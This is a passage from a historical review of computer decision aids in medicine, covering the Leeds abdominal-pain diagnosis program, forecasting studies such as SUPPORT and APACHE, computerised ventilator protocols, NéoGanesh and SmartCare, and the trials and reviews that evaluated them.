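Nearly all the comparisons that favour networks leave open whether a good regression on the same patients would have done as well. A decisive study would fit both models to the same inputs. The regression would include curved terms for measurements such as age and temperature, and the interactions that doctors expect. A separate team would hold the test patients' data until both models were final.

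Such a study would need many more deaths than Dybowski's test group had. Suppose a regression has an AUC of 0.80, one patient in five dies, and the regression's and network's AUCs have a correlation of 0.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01, researchers would need about 1,200 deaths, or roughly 6,000 test patients. If the correlation were only 0.5, they would need five times as many. National registries are large enough in either case.

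The test patients should also come from other hospitals and later years. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found that such tests were still uncommon, though increasing, and that models generally did worse on outside data. Researchers also relied on the same few datasets, so even an external test often meant moving a model between two commonly used datasets that don't include most ICUs.

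*Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, a study from October 2025, has several of the right features. Its researchers compared machine learning with both plain regression and regression that allows curved relationships, and tested the models on 4,878 later patients at the same American health system and 12,290 at another in Oregon. The study's weakness is that the models were built on 991 patients, not many more than the 800 below which Clermont's models began to fail.

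The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how large a gain is worth having. If a network's AUC is 0.02 higher, then in two more of every 100 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, it gives the higher risk to the patient who died. Whether that gain justifies replacing a formula the hospital's staff can read depends on what doctors would do differently with the better predictions.

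## Did computer advice change what doctors did?

A few research teams gave doctors a computer's diagnosis or forecast and then recorded what the doctors did. The longest run of such studies began in Leeds, in northern England, where the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built a program for acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that started within the past week. A surgeon has to decide quickly whether such a patient needs an operation, because an inflamed appendix may burst if left too long. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) gives a death rate of 1.7% for patients with a burst appendix and 0.3% for other appendicitis patients. But about half of the patients who reach hospital with acute abdominal pain have non-specific pain, which usually goes away without anyone finding a cause, and an operation only exposes them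 to risk.

### How the Leeds program reached a diagnosis

De Dombal's team counted how often each symptom had occurred in past patients with each of seven conditions, including non-specific pain. For a new patient, the program combined these frequencies using Bayes' theorem rather than applying rules. The theorem calculates the probability of a disease from how common it is and how often patients with the disease have the same findings.

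A small example uses two conditions and two symptoms. In the team's first trial, 85 patients had appendicitis and 149 had non-specific pain. The symptom frequencies in this example are invented. Pain moves to the lower right of the abdomen in 60% of appendicitis patients and 20% of the others. The abdominal muscles tense under the doctor's hand, a sign called guarding, in 70% and 20% respectively.

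| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 85 | 149 |
| Pain moved to the lower right | 51 | 29.8 |
| Pain moved, with guarding | 35.7 | 6.0 |
| Pain moved, no guarding | 15.3 | 23.8 |

For a patient with both findings, the probability of appendicitis is

$$\frac{35.7}{35.7 + 6.0} = 0.86$$

Without guarding it is 15.3/39.1, or 39%.

Like other simple Bayesian programs, this one ignored overlaps between symptoms. If guarding were more common among patients with non-specific pain that had moved, say 50% instead of 20%, the 86% would fall to 71%. But researchers who later allowed for such overlaps in abdominal pain data found no significant gain in accuracy.

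The mix of patients matters much more. In a later British trial, only 6% of the patients had appendicitis. If the other 94% had non-specific pain, the same two findings would mean a 40% probability of appendicitis instead of 86%. A program using its Leeds frequencies at such a hospital would diagnose appendicitis far too often.

According to Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the team checked whether different doctors interpreted each symptom the same way and dropped the items on which doctors disagreed too much. The team also tried replacing the counted frequencies with doctors' own estimates, which made the program significantly less accurate.

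### The first trials in Leeds

Between January and December 1971, the team studied 304 patients on one surgical unit. They gave the program the symptoms that the registrar, a middle-ranking doctor, had recorded on first seeing each patient. They did not show the program's answers to the treating doctors. The final diagnosis usually came from the operation.

The program was right in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, the registrars in 77.0% and the house surgeons, the most junior, in 72.2%. The program correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis. It mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis six times, and the senior doctors did so 27 times. The team calculated that following the program would have led to six unnecessary operations instead of more than 20. Six patients with appendicitis waited over eight hours for surgery, and following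 the program would have delayed none of them.

The comparison was fairly strict on the program. The team counted it as wrong for eight patients whose conditions it did not cover, and for two whose symptoms the doctors could not agree on. The senior doctors also often saw patients hours later, when the diagnosis was clearer.

The team continued until August 1972 and reported on 552 patients in the *British Medical Journal* in 1974. The program's accuracy was 91.5% and the senior doctors' was 81.2%, but de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks noticed that the doctors had improved markedly during the trial. The share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and unnecessary operations dropped sharply. After the trial ended, both figures moved back towards their earlier levels.

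The program's diagnoses can't explain all of this, since the team withheld them from the doctors in 1971. De Dombal and his colleagues suggested that doctors also benefited, at least for a short time, from constant feedback and from the discipline of supplying data in the form a computer needs.

### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) tested whether the system would work elsewhere, in eight British centres with more than 250 doctors. It compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period with 12,662 seen after the system arrived. By then, the program ran on a desktop computer and drew on records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries, and this time the doctors could see its diagnosis.

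| | Baseline | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after tests and senior review | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix burst before removal | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Unnecessary operations per year | 313 | 174 |
| Serious errors in management, such as a 24-hour delay to necessary surgery | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Chance could easily explain the fall in deaths (p = 0.34), but the other improvements were too large to explain that way. The rate of deaths linked to a serious management error did fall significantly, but it was based on only about seven deaths at baseline and five afterwards. Adams and colleagues estimated that the centres had avoided 278 operations and 8,516 nights in hospital over two years, and recommended wider use of the system in the National Health Service.

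Part of the gain in accuracy came from counting a case as wrong if the first doctor wrote down no diagnosis. Such cases fell from 14% of all cases to about 2%, probably because the new form asked for a diagnosis. If the doctors were right about 65% of the time in the cases they would once have left blank, this accounts for about eight of the 20 points gained.

More broadly, Liu and colleagues argued that the trial was eight separate studies, because each centre had used its own protocol, and that the results should not have been pooled. None of the centres had randomised doctors or patients to a concurrent control group without the system. Other changes in a hospital over three years could have contributed to the results, and so could the doctors' knowledge that somebody was checking their work.

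### The form, the feedback or the computer?

Doctors using the system filled in a structured form that prompted them to ask about each symptom. Many also received reports on how their diagnoses had turned out, and some received the program's diagnosis. Four of the eight centres divided their 112 doctors into groups that used different parts of the system. Adams and colleagues reported that first diagnoses were right in 45.7% of cases at baseline, 56.7% with the form alone and 64.8% with the form and the computer. Every hospital averaged at least 68% when doctors also received feedback. The researchers concluded that the form and the computer had contributed about equally to the improvement.

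Friedman and Wyatt reanalysed the same study and reached a very different conclusion. According to Liu and colleagues, they attributed 14 points of the 27-point improvement after six months to the form, 13 to feedback and only one to the computer's advice (the parts add up to 28 because of rounding). Timing may explain the difference. If the computer helped doctors learn faster in the early months and doctors without it then caught up, it would look useful over the whole period but nearly useless at the end.

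Sutton had already challenged the computer's role in two 1989 papers. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, he called the earlier studies biased and statistically naive, but accepted that patients had done better after the system arrived. He thought much of the improvement came from the structured forms and some from the feedback, and that future work should focus on both. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, he reported on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The original program was right in 48% to 59% of them and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65%.

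A program that was 92% accurate in Leeds did worse than the doctors in Scotland. In the multicentre study it had been right in 68% of the cases entered, only slightly more often than the junior doctors who used it. Hasman attributes such losses partly to differences in which patients family doctors send to each hospital, which change how common each disease is there. He also notes that doctors in different places interpreted the same terms differently. Developers may also have tested their own programs more leniently. Liu and colleagues analysed 32 tests of decision tools for abdominal pain and found that the tools performed much better at the site that developed them than at an independent one, and better when their developers ran the test.

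John Wellwood, a surgeon at Whipps Cross Hospital in London who had taken part in the multicentre study, ran the trial that came closest to settling the dispute. Published in 1992, it randomised 40 doctors to four groups, who saw 5,193 patients between them. Liu and colleagues searched for controlled trials of computer advice on abdominal pain and found this to be the only one that met their standards. They recalculated its results:

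| Group | Patients | Appendicitis recognised by first doctor | Admitted to hospital | Burst appendix | Unnecessary operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1,610 | 28.4% | 42.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Form | 1,598 | 42.4% | 38.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Form and computer | 986 | 47.9% | 38.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Form, computer and monthly feedback | 999 | 45.6% | 34.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The form reduced admissions by 4.6 percentage points, and adding the computer did not reduce them further. Adding monthly feedback meetings reduced them by another 4.3 points. The differences between groups were statistically significant for admissions but not for burst appendices or unnecessary operations. Doctors with the form recognised more cases of appendicitis, though Liu and colleagues give two p-values for this, 0.035 and 0.07, one below and one above the usual limit of 0.05.

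This is good evidence that the form changed what doctors did, but weaker evidence that the advice was worthless, because doctors often did not see it in time. Doctors in the computer group used the computer in 50% of eligible cases and had its output before making their diagnosis in only 39%. If timely advice had raised accuracy by ten percentage points in those cases, the group's average would have risen by only about four.

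The trial was also too small to measure rare outcomes. Burst appendices were about half as common in the three groups with the form as in the group without it. Wellwood would have needed about 3,600 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, and more because each doctor treated many patients.

The form has not always helped either. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) covers 3,073 patients at a Swedish hospital where doctors used a structured form from 1997 to 2000. The first diagnosis was right in 54% of cases, compared with 58% of 790 patients in 1996. The study was not randomised, so the slight fall may have other causes, but the result does not support the idea that a form is enough by itself.

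Liu and colleagues also estimated that a paper form was 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer, based on the price of a handheld computer (£70 to £450) and a sheet of paper (under 50p). This exaggerates the difference, since a computer can be used for hundreds of patients and each sheet for only one. But they are right that a hospital has little reason to buy the computer if the two have the same effect.

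### Why doctors stopped using it

Doctors seldom used the Leeds program for long. At one centre in the multicentre study, use fell from 64% of cases to 10%. In 1987, seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system, and within 12 months only two still used it routinely. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), based on interviews with staff in those districts, attributed this to a lack of support from consultants, junior doctors' negative attitude and too little clerical help.

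Clerical help mattered because the program took time to use. Hasman puts this at five minutes per patient, or 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients. In the multicentre study, doctors operated the computer themselves in 44% of the cases where they could have used it, and research assistants operated it in 30%.

Hasman doubted that confident doctors would consult such a program even if it were quicker. He cited a study of a computerised protocol for treating fractures, in which junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans but made the right diagnosis less than 60% of the time. He concluded that such a program would be widely used only as part of a system that already held the patient's data.

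Sometimes the problem was hospital procedure rather than doctors' decisions. In a 1989 report on a field trial of ACORN, his computer adviser for coronary care, Wyatt found that delays in admitting patients with chest pain came largely from the way the hospital moved them from the emergency department to the coronary care unit. Better advice on whom to admit could do little to shorten those delays.

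### Forecasts for the seriously ill

A forecast of death is harder to act on than a diagnosis. A surgeon who learns that a patient probably has appendicitis knows what to do next, but a 60% risk of death does not point to any particular treatment. Two large studies tested whether doctors would still act on such forecasts, and they had opposite results.

The American study was SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments. William Knaus, who had developed APACHE, helped lead it. In the first phase, researchers observed 4,301 seriously ill patients at five teaching hospitals and found many shortcomings in their care. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care.

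In the second phase, the researchers randomised groups of doctors caring for 4,804 patients. Doctors in the intervention group received forecasts of each patient's chance of surviving up to six months, likely result of resuscitation, and risk of severe disability. A trained nurse also talked to patients, families and doctors about what the patients wanted.

The results, published in *JAMA* in 1995, showed no improvement on any of the study's main measures. Doctors in both groups wrote do-not-resuscitate orders at about the same rate and time, and their patients spent about the same number of days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctor, compared with 37% in the control group. Pain and hospital costs did not fall either.

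Murray, Teasdale and colleagues (1993), in *Does prediction of outcome alter patient management?*, studied 1,025 patients with severe head injuries in four British neurosurgical units. Doctors received computer forecasts of recovery during one period but not during the others. When they had the forecasts, they used intensive measures such as ventilation 39% less often for patients with the worst outlook, and more often for patients likely to do better.

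The SUPPORT researchers concluded that more information and more opportunities to talk may not be enough to change established practice, and they called for more forceful measures. The forecasts often seem to have gone unused. In the study's interviews, doctors remembered receiving them for about 60% of the patients and said they had discussed them with the patient or family for about 15%.

The forecasts may also have added little to what doctors knew. The SUPPORT model had an AUC of 0.78 on patients in the second phase, and doctors' own estimates separated survivors from those who died about equally well. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.82, but the gain may have been too small to affect decisions about individual patients.

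For many patients the forecast was not decisive, either, and a doctor who waited for one that left no hope would usually have waited too long. The researchers later looked back at patients who had died. A week before death, the typical patient had a predicted 51% chance of living two more months, and on the day before death the chance was still 17%.

Head-injury patients were unconscious, and neurosurgeons largely decided on ventilation and similar measures themselves. Most of SUPPORT's targets, by contrast, required a difficult conversation between a doctor, a patient and often a family, and giving doctors a printed forecast does not start that conversation.

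Differences in design may also explain part of the contrast between the studies. Murray and colleagues compared different periods in the same units, without randomising doctors, and the Leeds surgeons had already shown how much doctors can change while researchers are watching them. SUPPORT had a control group treated over the same period, so its negative result is more reliable than Murray's finding. The forecasts probably did influence the neurosurgeons, though, because general changes in care are unlikely to have increased treatment for some patients and reduced it for others in line with their predicted outcomes.

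Even if the forecasts caused the change, it did not necessarily help patients. If doctors treat people with a poor forecast less intensively, more of them may die, and the forecast will seem accurate. Researchers who develop the next model from those patients' records will build this effect into it.

### What became of APACHE

Hospitals found APACHE more useful for judging units than for treating patients. If the predicted risks of a unit's 200 patients add up to 50 deaths and 60 die, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.2, and the unit's managers may want to know why. But APACHE's American formula predicted too few deaths in British hospitals in the 1990s, so an ordinary British unit would have looked worse than it should. Britain's national audit of intensive care published its own formula in 2007, partly to avoid this problem.

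Researchers adopted APACHE II even more widely. Trials of new sepsis drugs typically report each group's average score, so that readers can check whether the groups were equally ill and compare the patients with those in other trials.

In a trial of 1,690 patients with severe sepsis, published in 2001, 24.7% of those given drotrecogin alfa died, compared with 30.8% of those given a placebo. Most of the benefit was in patients with an APACHE II score of 25 or more. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for patients at high risk of death and gave APACHE II as an example of how to identify them. Doctors could then use a score designed to describe groups to decide whether a particular patient received the drug. A later trial found no benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2011.

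Some doctors also tried to use the score to identify patients who were certain to die. In Riyadh in the 1980s, René Chang developed a program that followed each patient's daily APACHE II score, adjusted for organ failure. In 1994, a team at Guy's Hospital in London reported in *The Lancet* that it had tested an algorithm of this type on 3,600 patients. The algorithm predicted that 137 of them would die, and 131 did.

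This is very accurate by the standards of the field, but six of the 137 patients predicted to die survived. A doctor who stopped treatment whenever the program predicted death would have stopped it for about one survivor in every 23 such patients. The program also missed most of the patients who died. Doctors would have had to accept these errors for help with a small minority of cases, many of which they probably already considered hopeless.

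### A trial that could separate advice from form

To measure the effect of the advice alone, researchers would have two equal groups of doctors enter the same data on the same electronic form and receive the same feedback, but show the program's diagnosis to only one group. Comparison with a third group keeping ordinary notes would show the effect of the form itself. SUPPORT could similarly have given every patient a nurse but only half of the doctors a forecast.

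Each doctor would record a diagnosis before the advice appeared and could change it afterwards. Researchers could then count how often doctors corrected a mistake after seeing the advice and how often they abandoned a correct diagnosis. The advice would appear automatically for every doctor in the advice group, which would avoid the problem in Wellwood's trial, where the output often arrived late or not at all.

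Adams and colleagues had argued that randomising patients made little sense because the system was meant to teach the doctor. A doctor who learns something from the program will use it on later patients in both groups. Randomising doctors, as Wellwood did, largely solves this, and randomising whole hospitals would also stop doctors in different groups from sharing what they learned. Some specialists in medical computing still doubted that randomised trials suited their systems, but Liu and colleagues regarded them as the only reliable way to rule out unknown causes of an improvement.

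The trial would have to be large. If the form alone gives 57% correct first diagnoses, researchers would need about 1,500 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 62%, assuming all the patients were independent. Patients of the same doctor are not independent, because some doctors are better than others. With 130 patients per doctor, as in Wellwood's trial, and a correlation of 0.01 between patients of the same doctor, each group would need 2.29 times as many patients (1 + 129 × 0.01), or about 3,450 patients seen by 27 doctors.

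Detecting a benefit to patients would take a much larger trial. If 0.8% of patients in the form group had a burst appendix, as in Wellwood's trial, and the advice halved that rate, a trial would need about 13,400 patients and 100 doctors in each group.

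## Did systems wired to the patient fare better?

Doctors who used the Leeds program had to stop and type in each patient's findings, and many gave up. If poor fit with ward work was the main obstacle, as Miller and Masarie's criticism of the "Greek oracle" suggested, programs that received their data automatically should have done much better. Mechanical ventilation is a good test because a ventilator measures every breath, staff have to adjust it many times a day, and they can usually see within minutes or hours whether a change has helped. Ventilator Manager used a live feed of such data in about 1980 but never left the research stage. Teams in Salt Lake City and near Paris got further.

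### Ventilator instructions at LDS Hospital

LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City used an information system called HELP (Health Evaluation through Logical Processing), which had developed around the care of its ICU patients. Laboratories, the pharmacy and other departments sent their results to a single database, and nurses and therapists entered observations at bedside terminals. When a new result arrived, such as a blood test, HELP could automatically run the rules that depended on it, whereas MYCIN ran only when a doctor started a consultation.

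The hospital's database held much more than the readings from bedside monitors. Gardner and Clemmer (1992), in *Computers in the Intensive Care Unit*, report that laboratory results made up 42% of the data doctors used on teaching rounds in the shock and trauma unit, drugs and fluids 22%, nurses' observations 21% and the bedside monitor only 13%. Most earlier attempts to computerise ICUs had dealt only with the monitor.

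LDS first wrote its ventilator rules to make a trial fair. From 1987 to 1991, it compared ordinary ventilation for severe ARDS with a new treatment in which a machine outside the body removed carbon dioxide from the blood. The researchers worried that staff would pay more attention to patients on the unfamiliar machine, which could bias the result. *Performance of computerized protocols for the management of arterial oxygenation* (Henderson, Crapo and colleagues, 1992) reports that they therefore wrote one protocol for managing oxygen in both groups. A team of 14 doctors and nurses drew about 25 pages of flow diagrams and tried them on paper with 21 patients. Programmers then turned the diagrams into about 12,000 lines of code.

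The protocol mainly adjusted two settings. One was the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, which is 21% in ordinary air. The other was PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure), the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths and keeps the small air sacs from collapsing. Too much of either can injure the lungs. Gardner and Clemmer print a simplified fragment covering two hours of one patient's care:

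| Time | Oxygen in arterial blood (mm Hg) | Oxygen share | PEEP (cm of water) | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 49 | 40% | 10 | Raise oxygen to 60% and PEEP to 12; test blood in 15 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 58 | 60% | 12 | Wait; test blood in 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 59 | 60% | 12 | Raise PEEP to 14; test blood in 15 minutes |

The patient's oxygen was dangerously low at the start (a healthy adult's is roughly 80 to 100), so the protocol called for raising both settings at once. Fifteen minutes later, oxygen was still low but no longer an emergency. Staff following the protocol then left the settings alone, which makes sense because collapsed parts of the lung can take an hour or more to reopen after a rise in pressure. A doctor without a protocol might well have raised both settings again at 15 minutes. After two hours, oxygen had barely changed, so the protocol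 called for a little more pressure.

Each new blood result or reading from the oxygen sensor on the patient's skin triggered the rules, and an instruction appeared on the bedside terminal. Staff could carry it out, decline it, or suspend the protocol for situations it did not cover, such as surgery or dialysis.

Between September 1987 and May 1991, the program ran around the clock for 80 patients, 50 of whom were not in the trial, and issued 21,347 instructions. Staff followed 63.8% of them in the first eight patients and 92.3% in the other 72. Meanwhile, the share of correct instructions rose from 71.5% to 92.8% as programmers removed errors. Henderson and colleagues counted an instruction as correct if it matched the paper diagrams.

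In a detailed analysis of 12 patients, staff followed 97.5% of the computer's correct instructions but only 27.3% (82 of 300) of the incorrect ones. They had learned the rules well enough to recognise instructions based on bad data, and they often corrected the patient's record and ran the program again. Henderson and colleagues thought that following an incorrect instruction was rarely dangerous, because a typical step was small and an instruction could differ from the diagrams and still be reasonable. They also knew of no clinical errors that the protocols had caused.

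These figures show that staff accepted the rules, not that the rules were good. Doctors and nurses at the same hospital had written the rules.

HELP received blood results automatically, but staff had to type in the ventilator settings and often did so late. After the first eight patients, wrong instructions resulted from old, missing or unrepresentative data in 4.2% of cases and from software errors in 0.8%. If a therapist entered a PEEP of 25 as 5, for example, the program would keep giving wrong instructions until somebody corrected the entry. Training helped, but Henderson and colleagues expected its effect to be limited, because a nurse in an emergency will always attend to the patient before updating the record. They were testing a network that would collect readings directly from the bedside machines.

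Late and inaccurate data entry was the major problem in running the protocols. According to Henderson and colleagues, the major problem in creating them was getting doctors to agree on the rules, since each had to give up some personal habits of treatment. The team could not spell out how doctors decide whether a patient needs a drug to paralyse the muscles, so the protocol asked staff whether the patient needed one. Berg had described the same kind of difficulty in the tools he studied.

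### Moving the rules to other hospitals

Gardner and Clemmer wrote that survival in ARDS had improved about fourfold with the protocols. They compared 39% survival among patients in the LDS trial with 9% among earlier patients elsewhere. A comparison with past patients can't separate the effect of the protocols from other changes in care or from differences between the patients. The LDS result also came from a single hospital with an unusual computer system.

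To test the rules elsewhere, the LDS team had to separate them from HELP. Grant abstracts on Grantome, a website that lists American research grants, describe the plan. The team would write the rules in a format that followed the Arden standard, a common way of recording medical rules, then move them to a portable personal computer. In practice, they transferred the rules to a commercial ICU record system called ARGUS Windows and installed it at all 12 beds of the surgical ICU at King/Drew Medical Center, a county hospital in Los Angeles. Staff used ARGUS for routine breathing records, which supplied the data the rules needed. The team then tried the advice on five patients with ARDS before proposing a larger trial.

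Besides a copy of the rules, a hospital therefore needed a computer at each bed, staff who entered ventilator settings promptly, and doctors willing to follow a protocol that others had written.

The team proposed a trial of 400 patients at two hospitals. The published trial, *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation* (East, Heermann and colleagues, 1999), randomised 200 patients with ARDS at ten American centres to ventilation with or without the computerised protocol. The program ran for 32,055 hours and was active 96% of the time. It gave 38,546 instructions, about one every 50 minutes, and staff followed 94% of them.

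Survival and time in the ICU did not differ significantly between the groups. Patients in the protocol group had less organ dysfunction and much less overdistension, which is injury from overstretching the lungs.

The high rate of compliance is the trial's most impressive result. Shortliffe had blamed the difficulty of moving programs between hospitals on prejudice against anything invented elsewhere, yet most of these staff had not helped write the rules. They had agreed to take part in a trial, though, so they may have complied more than staff would at a hospital that had bought the software.

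With about 100 patients in each group, the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on survival. If half of the comparison group survived, the protocol would have had to raise survival to about 70% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial also had weaknesses that make its positive findings less certain. PEDro, a database of trials for physiotherapists, rates East and colleagues' trial four out of ten. Staff could have known which group the next patient would join, the two groups were not comparable at the start, and nobody was blinded to the treatment. The difference in overdistension is easier to believe than the difference in organ dysfunction, because the protocol directly controlled the pressures and volumes that cause overdistension.

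### NéoGanesh, an expert system that ran the ventilator

In the early 1990s, doctors and computer scientists at Henri Mondor Hospital in Créteil, near Paris, started work on a program that would adjust the ventilator directly. *NéoGanesh* (Dojat, Pachet and colleagues, 1997) describes the resulting closed-loop system, which did not need staff to read its instructions or carry them out.

Engineers had automated parts of ventilation before. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* dates the first approach to automated weaning to 1977. Most such methods used a fixed formula to keep one quantity, such as the volume of air breathed per minute, close to a target. Dojat and colleagues thought this could not replace a doctor, who also considers how the patient has been doing over the past few hours and changes the plan to suit. They wanted to put part of that reasoning into rules.

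NéoGanesh's designers deliberately limited it to pressure support, a mode for patients who can start their own breaths. When the patient begins to breathe in, the ventilator pushes in air at a set pressure. The higher the pressure, the less work the patient's muscles do, so weaning means lowering it until the patient can breathe without help. A doctor can do this by hand but has to be at the bedside to notice that the patient is ready for the next step.

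The program used three measurements: breathing rate, the size of each breath, and the carbon dioxide level at the end of each breath out. It sampled them every ten seconds and assessed the patient every two or five minutes, depending on what it had last done. It tried to keep the patient in a comfort zone of 12 to 28 breaths a minute, more than 300 mL per breath, and carbon dioxide below 55 mm Hg. Breathing rate was the most important measurement, since people whose breathing muscles are overloaded usually take fast, shallow breaths. The program loosened the limits for some patients, allowing 32 breaths a minute for someone with a neurological disorder, 250 mL per breath for someone who weighed 55 kg or less, and carbon dioxide up to 65 mm Hg for someone with chronic obstructive lung disease.

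The following invented case shows the logic, assuming steps of 2 cm of water:

| Pressure support (cm of water) | Breaths per minute | Breath size (mL) | Carbon dioxide (mm Hg) | Program's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21 | 460 | 41 | Stable, so lower to 11 |
| 11 | 33 | 310 | 46 | Breathing too fast, so raise to 13 |
| 13 | 22 | 450 | 42 | Stable again, so lower to 11 |
| 11 | 24 | 420 | 43 | Stable, so lower to 9 |
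| 9 | 25 | 400 | 44 | Stable, so suggest taking the patient off the ventilator |

NéoGanesh lowered the pressure only after a stable period, which was two hours in one example from Dojat and colleagues. A coughing patient may briefly breathe too fast, and a simple program would treat this as the end of the stable period. NéoGanesh ignored a short unstable spell between two similar, longer periods and joined those periods together. If the patient stopped breathing, the program immediately switched the ventilator to full mechanical ventilation.

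At a pressure of 9 cm of water, or 5 for a patient with a breathing hole in the neck, the ventilator mostly offsets the effort of breathing through the tube. A patient who stays comfortable at that pressure can probably breathe unaided. When a patient did so, the program advised the doctor to end ventilation, and the doctor decided whether to do it.

NéoGanesh had 21 rules for assessing the patient and choosing an action, 20 for reasoning about time, and 37 for controlling the order in which the program applied its rules. It had far fewer rules that could conflict than MYCIN did. It ignored heart failure, low oxygen and neurological problems, all of which can affect weaning. Dojat and colleagues wrote that the program's limitations were "also its strength", because more ambitious ventilator programs had not reached the bedside as working closed-loop systems.

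Their first tests were small but encouraging. Five patients spent 24 hours on NéoGanesh and 24 hours under the usual management, in random order. With the program, they spent 91% of the time in the comfort zone and 4% in a critical state, compared with 71% and 18% without it. The program was bound to have some advantage, since it had been written to keep patients within the same limits that the test used to measure success. In 38 other patients, the team compared the program's advice on ending ventilation with the usual bedside tests, including a period of breathing through a T-piece. Of the patients the program classed as ready, 89% managed without the ventilator, compared with 77% of those who passed the usual tests. Neither method held back a patient who could have managed.

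### SmartCare in trials

The German manufacturer Dräger built the method into its ventilators and sold it as SmartCare. The commercial version also runs the breathing test automatically. Once the pressure is low enough, it monitors the patient at the lowest setting and, if the patient remains stable, prompts staff to consider removing the tube.

François Lellouche and colleagues published the first randomised trial in 2006, with 144 patients at five European centres. In most of these, doctors in the comparison group followed written weaning protocols. *Wean Earlier and Automatically with New technology (the WEAN study)*, the plan for a later Canadian trial, summarises the results:

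| | Doctors and nurses | Computer-driven weaning |
|---|---|---|
| Median weaning time | 4 days | 2 days |
| Median total time on the ventilator | 9 days | 6.5 days |
| Median ICU stay | 15.5 days | 12 days |
| On the ventilator for more than 21 days | 15.7% | 6.7% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last could have been due to chance. No earlier expert system in intensive care had such good evidence of a benefit to patients.

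Later trials of SmartCare were less favourable. Louise Rose and coworkers randomised 102 patients at one Australian hospital and found no reduction in weaning time or complications. A Brazilian trial by Taniguchi, Timenetsky and colleagues, *Spontaneous breathing trial reduces mechanical ventilation weaning when compared with SmartCare™ ventilation* (2013), found that staff who checked each patient daily and then ran a breathing test weaned patients faster than SmartCare did. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings*, a 2024 review, lists three SmartCare studies with shorter weaning and four with similar times.

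Differences in staffing may account for some of this. Australian ICUs usually assign one nurse to each ventilated patient, and a nurse who is always at the bedside is likely to notice quickly when the patient is ready for less support. SmartCare would help more in a unit where nobody checks the settings between morning and evening rounds. Hanson and Marshall's argument about experts applies here too, with the nurse as the expert.

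In 2014, Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, pooled the trials in several reviews. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of one of them, covered 21 trials of all types of automated weaning, with 1,676 patients. Automation shortened weaning by 30% on average. The reduction was 42% in general and medical ICUs, with a plausible range of 10% to 63%, but the review found no effect in surgical ICUs. SmartCare shortened weaning by 28%, while Adaptive Support Ventilation, a formula-based mode from the Swiss manufacturer Hamilton Medical, made almost no difference.

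*Automated weaning and spontaneous breathing trial systems versus non-automated weaning strategies* (Burns, Lellouche and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the use of SmartCare after surgery and found no benefit in time on the ventilator or length of stay. Many surgical patients need a ventilator only until the anaesthetic wears off. A 28% reduction saves about 34 hours when weaning takes five days, but only about 1 hour 40 minutes when it takes six hours.

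The size of the average benefit also depended on how the reviewers analysed the data. A few patients take weeks to wean, so Rose and colleagues compared weaning times on a logarithmic scale, which gives those patients less influence. When they used plain hours, the overall difference was 45 minutes and could have been due to chance, although SmartCare alone still saved about 38 hours. Results also varied between trials far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular hospital should expect.

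Reviewers disagreed about whether a good written protocol would do just as well. When the results were analysed in hours, automated systems beat usual care but not protocols. On a logarithmic scale, it made no difference which of the two they were compared with. Pooled trials of SmartCare alone suggested a larger benefit over protocols than over unstructured care, the opposite of what one would expect if the computer merely did the job of a protocol.

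### Closed-loop and advisory systems up to 2026

The evidence for automated weaning looked stronger by 2025. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) updated the Cochrane review with 62 trials and 5,052 patients. Automated systems shortened ventilation by 24%, and fewer patients needed the breathing tube put back. Cochrane's *Can automated systems reduce the time people spend on breathing machines* reports a reduction of about 1.7 days for adults. Deaths were about the same. The reviewers thought hospitals should consider adopting the systems. They rated their confidence as moderate, partly because results varied so much. The average trial had only about 80 patients.

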